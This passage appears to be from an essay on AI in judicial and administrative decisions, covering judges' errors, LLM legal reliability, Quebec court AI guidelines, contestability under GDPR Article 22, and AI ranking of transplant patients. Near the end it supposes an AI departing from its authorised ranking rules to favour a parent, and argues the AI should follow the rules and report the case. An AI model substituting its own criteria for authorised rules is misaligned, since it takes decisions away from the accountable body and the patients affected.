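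The judges in the second experiment are harder to defend as wise. Holger Spamann and Daniel Klerman, who ran the original version with judges, summarised their results in a post published by Lutzi (2023), *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*. The judges did not favour the more sympathetic party, so compassion can't explain why they departed from the law. They somewhat favoured the person suing, and those who were supposed to apply the looser standard tended to follow the older rule about where the accident happened. A judge might have a good reason to side with an injured passenger, but using the wrong test looks more like a mistake. Some departures under the looser standard may not have been errors, though, since it gives judges more discretion.

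Researchers could learn more by telling the judges in the war crimes case how much sympathy had affected their decisions. Judges who defended its influence would be revealing a difference in values, while those who were embarrassed by it would be admitting a mistake by their own standards.

GPT-5's perfect score is impressive, but Spamann and Klerman's results were public by 2023, so its training data may have included them. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found language models much less dependable, with legal interpretations that were unstable and differed from people's. Some scholars still hope that the models will interpret contracts more cheaply and consistently than courts do.

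A perfectly consistent AI may only be applying one side's values. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that tested whether five AI systems would recommend breaking a contract to take a more profitable deal, if the person breaking it can fully compensate the other party. Many economists would say yes, because he gains and nobody loses. Others think that people should keep their promises. When not told to act as a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. The experiment covered 158,388 decisions, but collecting more would not show which system was right. A court that chose one of these systems would also be choosing a view about promises, perhaps without realising it.

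### Is a better decision enough?

Some legal scholars think that people are entitled to a good decision, whether it comes from a human or a machine. Cox attributes versions of this view to Cary Coglianese, who wrote of "a right to a better decision", and Aziz Huq, who proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality. Supporters point out that human judges are biased too, and that nobody can directly observe how they think either.

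This argument is convincing when people agree on what would make a decision better. Most patients would rather have the more accurate reading of a scan, even if it came from a computer. Researchers can check whether an AI's estimates of the risk of reoffending are well calibrated, but they can't do the same for its prison sentences. Huq's further conditions would rule out some bad systems, but people also disagree about what equality requires, as they did when they argued over COMPAS's error rates.

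Coglianese could fairly reply that human judges have the same problem, and somebody has to sentence the burglar. An AI might also have advantages that nearly everyone would welcome. If it gave the same sentences as current judges but cut defendants' wait from fourteen months to two, people could call that an improvement without a theory of punishment, though they could still object to a machine passing the sentence.

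Cox objects that designers who fix an AI's objective in advance ignore their own doubts about whether it is the right one. But she also rejects a popular argument for human judges, that they can explain how they reached their decisions. Suppose a judge thinks six years is probably the right sentence but chooses four, because six would be a terrible injustice if she were wrong. Her written opinion may leave out her doubts and argue that the law supports four years. Her stated reasons would then be incomplete, although she decided sensibly and had nothing shameful to hide. Posner raised a similar problem in his lecture, that a model's plausible legal arguments may not be what led to its decision. So requiring stated reasons to match the real ones doesn't clearly favour human judges or AI.

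### Courts that reserve judging for people

Other people think judging belongs to humans however accurate AI becomes. In September 2026, Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts announced common guidelines on judges' use of generative AI. Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026) describes them as recommendations, intended particularly for courts without their own secure, authorised AI tool. The preamble to the official text, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, reaffirms that judging is a fundamentally human function. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), judges may use AI for some supporting tasks, but not to replace their reasoning, assessment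 of evidence or deliberation.

The Superior Court of Québec has also tested AI as an assistant to judges. Its *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports a trial with 22 volunteer judges, about 11 per cent of the court's bench, between December 2025 and March 2026. The court's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* states that the project was "in no way intended to automate legal reasoning" or replace judges. Excellent results would therefore have been a reason to give judges better assistants, but would not have changed the court's view of who should decide.

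Other Canadian bodies have comparable rules. Under the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, AI cannot supplant judges' exclusive responsibility for decisions, according to Torys' *AI will not be judging you*. Canada's Federal Court is less restrictive, saying in a survey published as Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* that it would not use AI to make rulings without first consulting the public. The court thus treats an AI judge as something the public might authorise, as well as a technical problem.

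A Quebec judgment from April 2026 illustrates the difference between a bad decision and an unauthorised one. The Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent legal precedents, probably invented by an AI. According to The Tribune's opinion piece *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks*, the judge also ruled that the arbitrator could not delegate his decision to a third party, let alone to a language model. Anyone could discover that the precedents were fake by looking them up, but the delegation would have been unauthorised even if every precedent had been real.

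Who decides a case may matter even if the decision would be the same. Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court's power to bind people depends on its giving reasons for the particular case, which a human judge has written and can defend (paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power*, 2026). Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) that even an AI that accurately predicted a good judge's decision would be relying on correlations, such as patterns in the wording of legal texts.

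These arguments are less persuasive because language models can now write detailed reasons about a particular case, and human judges sometimes rely on their clerks' drafts. A stronger reason to want a human judge is that someone should be answerable for the sentence. Posner said that in very close cases he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it." Lawyers can question a judge's reasons, voters or officials can remove her in some countries, and she has to live with her decision.

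Anyone who holds this view has to accept that some decisions may be worse. If an AI would jail fewer innocent people, keeping human judges would mean jailing more of them. Worse decisions are easier to avoid in private disputes, where two companies can agree to use an AI arbitrator, as some already can through a platform from the American Arbitration Association. A burglar can't choose who sentences him, so his consent can't justify using an AI.

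### Grounds for a challenge

A person who loses may also want a way to overturn the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out when such a challenge should succeed. It starts from the decision-maker's own principles, such as a bank's aim of lending only to people who will repay. A decision is *normatively correct* if it fits the facts, so the bank approves someone who would repay and refuses someone who would not. It is *epistemically correct* if the person's accurate details justify it, given the risk the bank has chosen to accept.

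Suppose the bank lends when the chance of repayment is above 90 per cent.

| | Chance that accurate details justify | What the bank's model estimates | Decision | Would he repay? | Epistemically correct? | Normatively correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper 1 | 95% | 85% | Refused | Yes | No | No |
| Shopkeeper 2 | 85% | 85% | Refused | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shopkeeper 3 | 95% | 95% | Approved | No | Yes | No |

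The bank could have avoided its mistake about the first shopkeeper. It was only unlucky with the other two, though the second could still get his refusal overturned with strong new evidence that he would repay.

Software that explains a model's decisions is often not enough to win a challenge. It might reveal that the bank's model would have approved the first shopkeeper if he had asked for a larger loan. That is odd enough to suggest that the model is wrong about people like him, but it might still be right about him. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three better grounds:

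- The bank has false information about him, and correcting it would change the decision.
- It has ignored evidence that would overturn the decision, such as a signed contract with a reliable customer.
- Other models with equally good support disagree about him, which they call *predictive multiplicity*. The refusal then depends on which model the bank happened to pick.

The burglar could use the same grounds against a risk score. He might show that the court had someone else's conviction on his record, that the score did not account for his recovery from addiction, or that an equally accurate tool rated him low risk. He could not use these grounds to show that the judge cares too much about deterrence. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people may object to a decision-maker's principles or to how much risk it accepts, but they set those objections aside. So a decision they call "normatively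 correct" can still be contested. Better data about the parties might never end the disagreement between GPT-5 and Claude about breaking contracts, even though that disagreement looks like predictive multiplicity.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a legal right to challenge some automated decisions. Article 22, as adopted in 2016, generally protects people from decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In the third, the authorising law must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22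 doesn't require these to include a right to contest the decision.

Article 22 also sets no standard for when a challenge should succeed. An official could listen to the shopkeeper and then confirm the refusal because the computer recommended it. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to the kinds of evidence they describe, which would make the right to contest more useful. The GDPR would not help the burglar much, because separate EU rules cover personal data in criminal cases.

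### Letting an AI rank transplant patients

Suppose a public body sets the weights for a lung transplant waiting list, much as the US transplant network does, and lets an AI rank the patients. The AI reads their medical records, estimates how long each would live with and without a transplant, and applies the weights. Different parts of this job need different kinds of justification.

| Part of the job | What would justify relying on it | How someone could challenge it |
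|---|---|---|
| Estimating survival | Comparing the estimates with what happens to patients | A doctor shows that the AI used a wrong record or ignored a test |
| Applying the weights | Recalculating the scores | Anyone with the figures points out a mistake |
| Choosing the weights and what counts as a benefit | A decision by a body that people accept as entitled to make it | Patients and the public ask the body to change the rule for everyone |
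| Handling cases the rules did not foresee | Permission for named people to make exceptions | A doctor asks for an exception, and the body reviews how often they are granted |

The body could first run the AI for a year without following its rankings. Suppose the AI estimates that each of 400 patients has a 25 per cent chance of dying within three months without a transplant. If it is right and none of them gets one, about 100 should die, and the number would usually fall between 83 and 117. If 150 died, the AI would be seriously underestimating the danger. In practice, some patients would get lungs during those three months, so researchers would have to estimate what would have happened to them without a transplant.

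For the second part of the job, the body wants fidelity to an authority. Suppose the AI moves a mother of three young children ahead of a patient with a higher score. Some people would call that wise and humane, but the body hasn't authorised the AI to consider whether patients have children, so the ranking is an error under the rules, even if the rules ought to change. It would be better for the AI to follow the score and report the case, so that the body could debate whether parents should get priority. The body would also want to hear about a disagreement that came from a misread file, and it could investigate both kinds of disagreement without knowing in advance which was wise.

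The AI could also help choose the weights by forecasting how many years of life a change would add and how many more patients would die waiting. Before letting the AI make the choice as well, the body would have to tell it how many years of life make up for a death.

Patients would need to be able to appeal quickly. If the AI misreads a record and predicts that a patient would live 180 days rather than 30 without a transplant, the US formula with its current weights would give her nearly 14 points too few out of 100. She could easily miss out on a pair of lungs, and nobody can reverse the decision once surgeons have transplanted them into someone else. She and her doctor should therefore be able to see and correct her ratings while she waits.

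Predictive multiplicity is a less helpful ground for appeal here than at a bank. Suppose one model predicts that a patient will live for 60 days without a transplant and another, equally accurate, predicts 120 days, a difference of about 6 points. A bank that accepts a challenge like this can make one more loan, but if the public body accepts it, the patient moves ahead of others who didn't appeal, even though they might also have done better under the other model. The body could treat patients more equally by averaging the two models' estimates for everyone.

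A patient who thinks urgency should count for more than benefit may have no error to point to. If an appeal panel agreed with her and changed only her score, that would be unfair to everyone else on the list. She needs a way to get the weights changed, such as a public consultation before each vote and an expiry date that forces the body to vote again, like the one on the US network's extra five points for distance. In an EU country, the ranking might well depend on a law that authorises it. In that case Article 22 would not guarantee her a right to contest the ranking, so legislators should write into that law a way to challenge errors and a way to challenge the weights.
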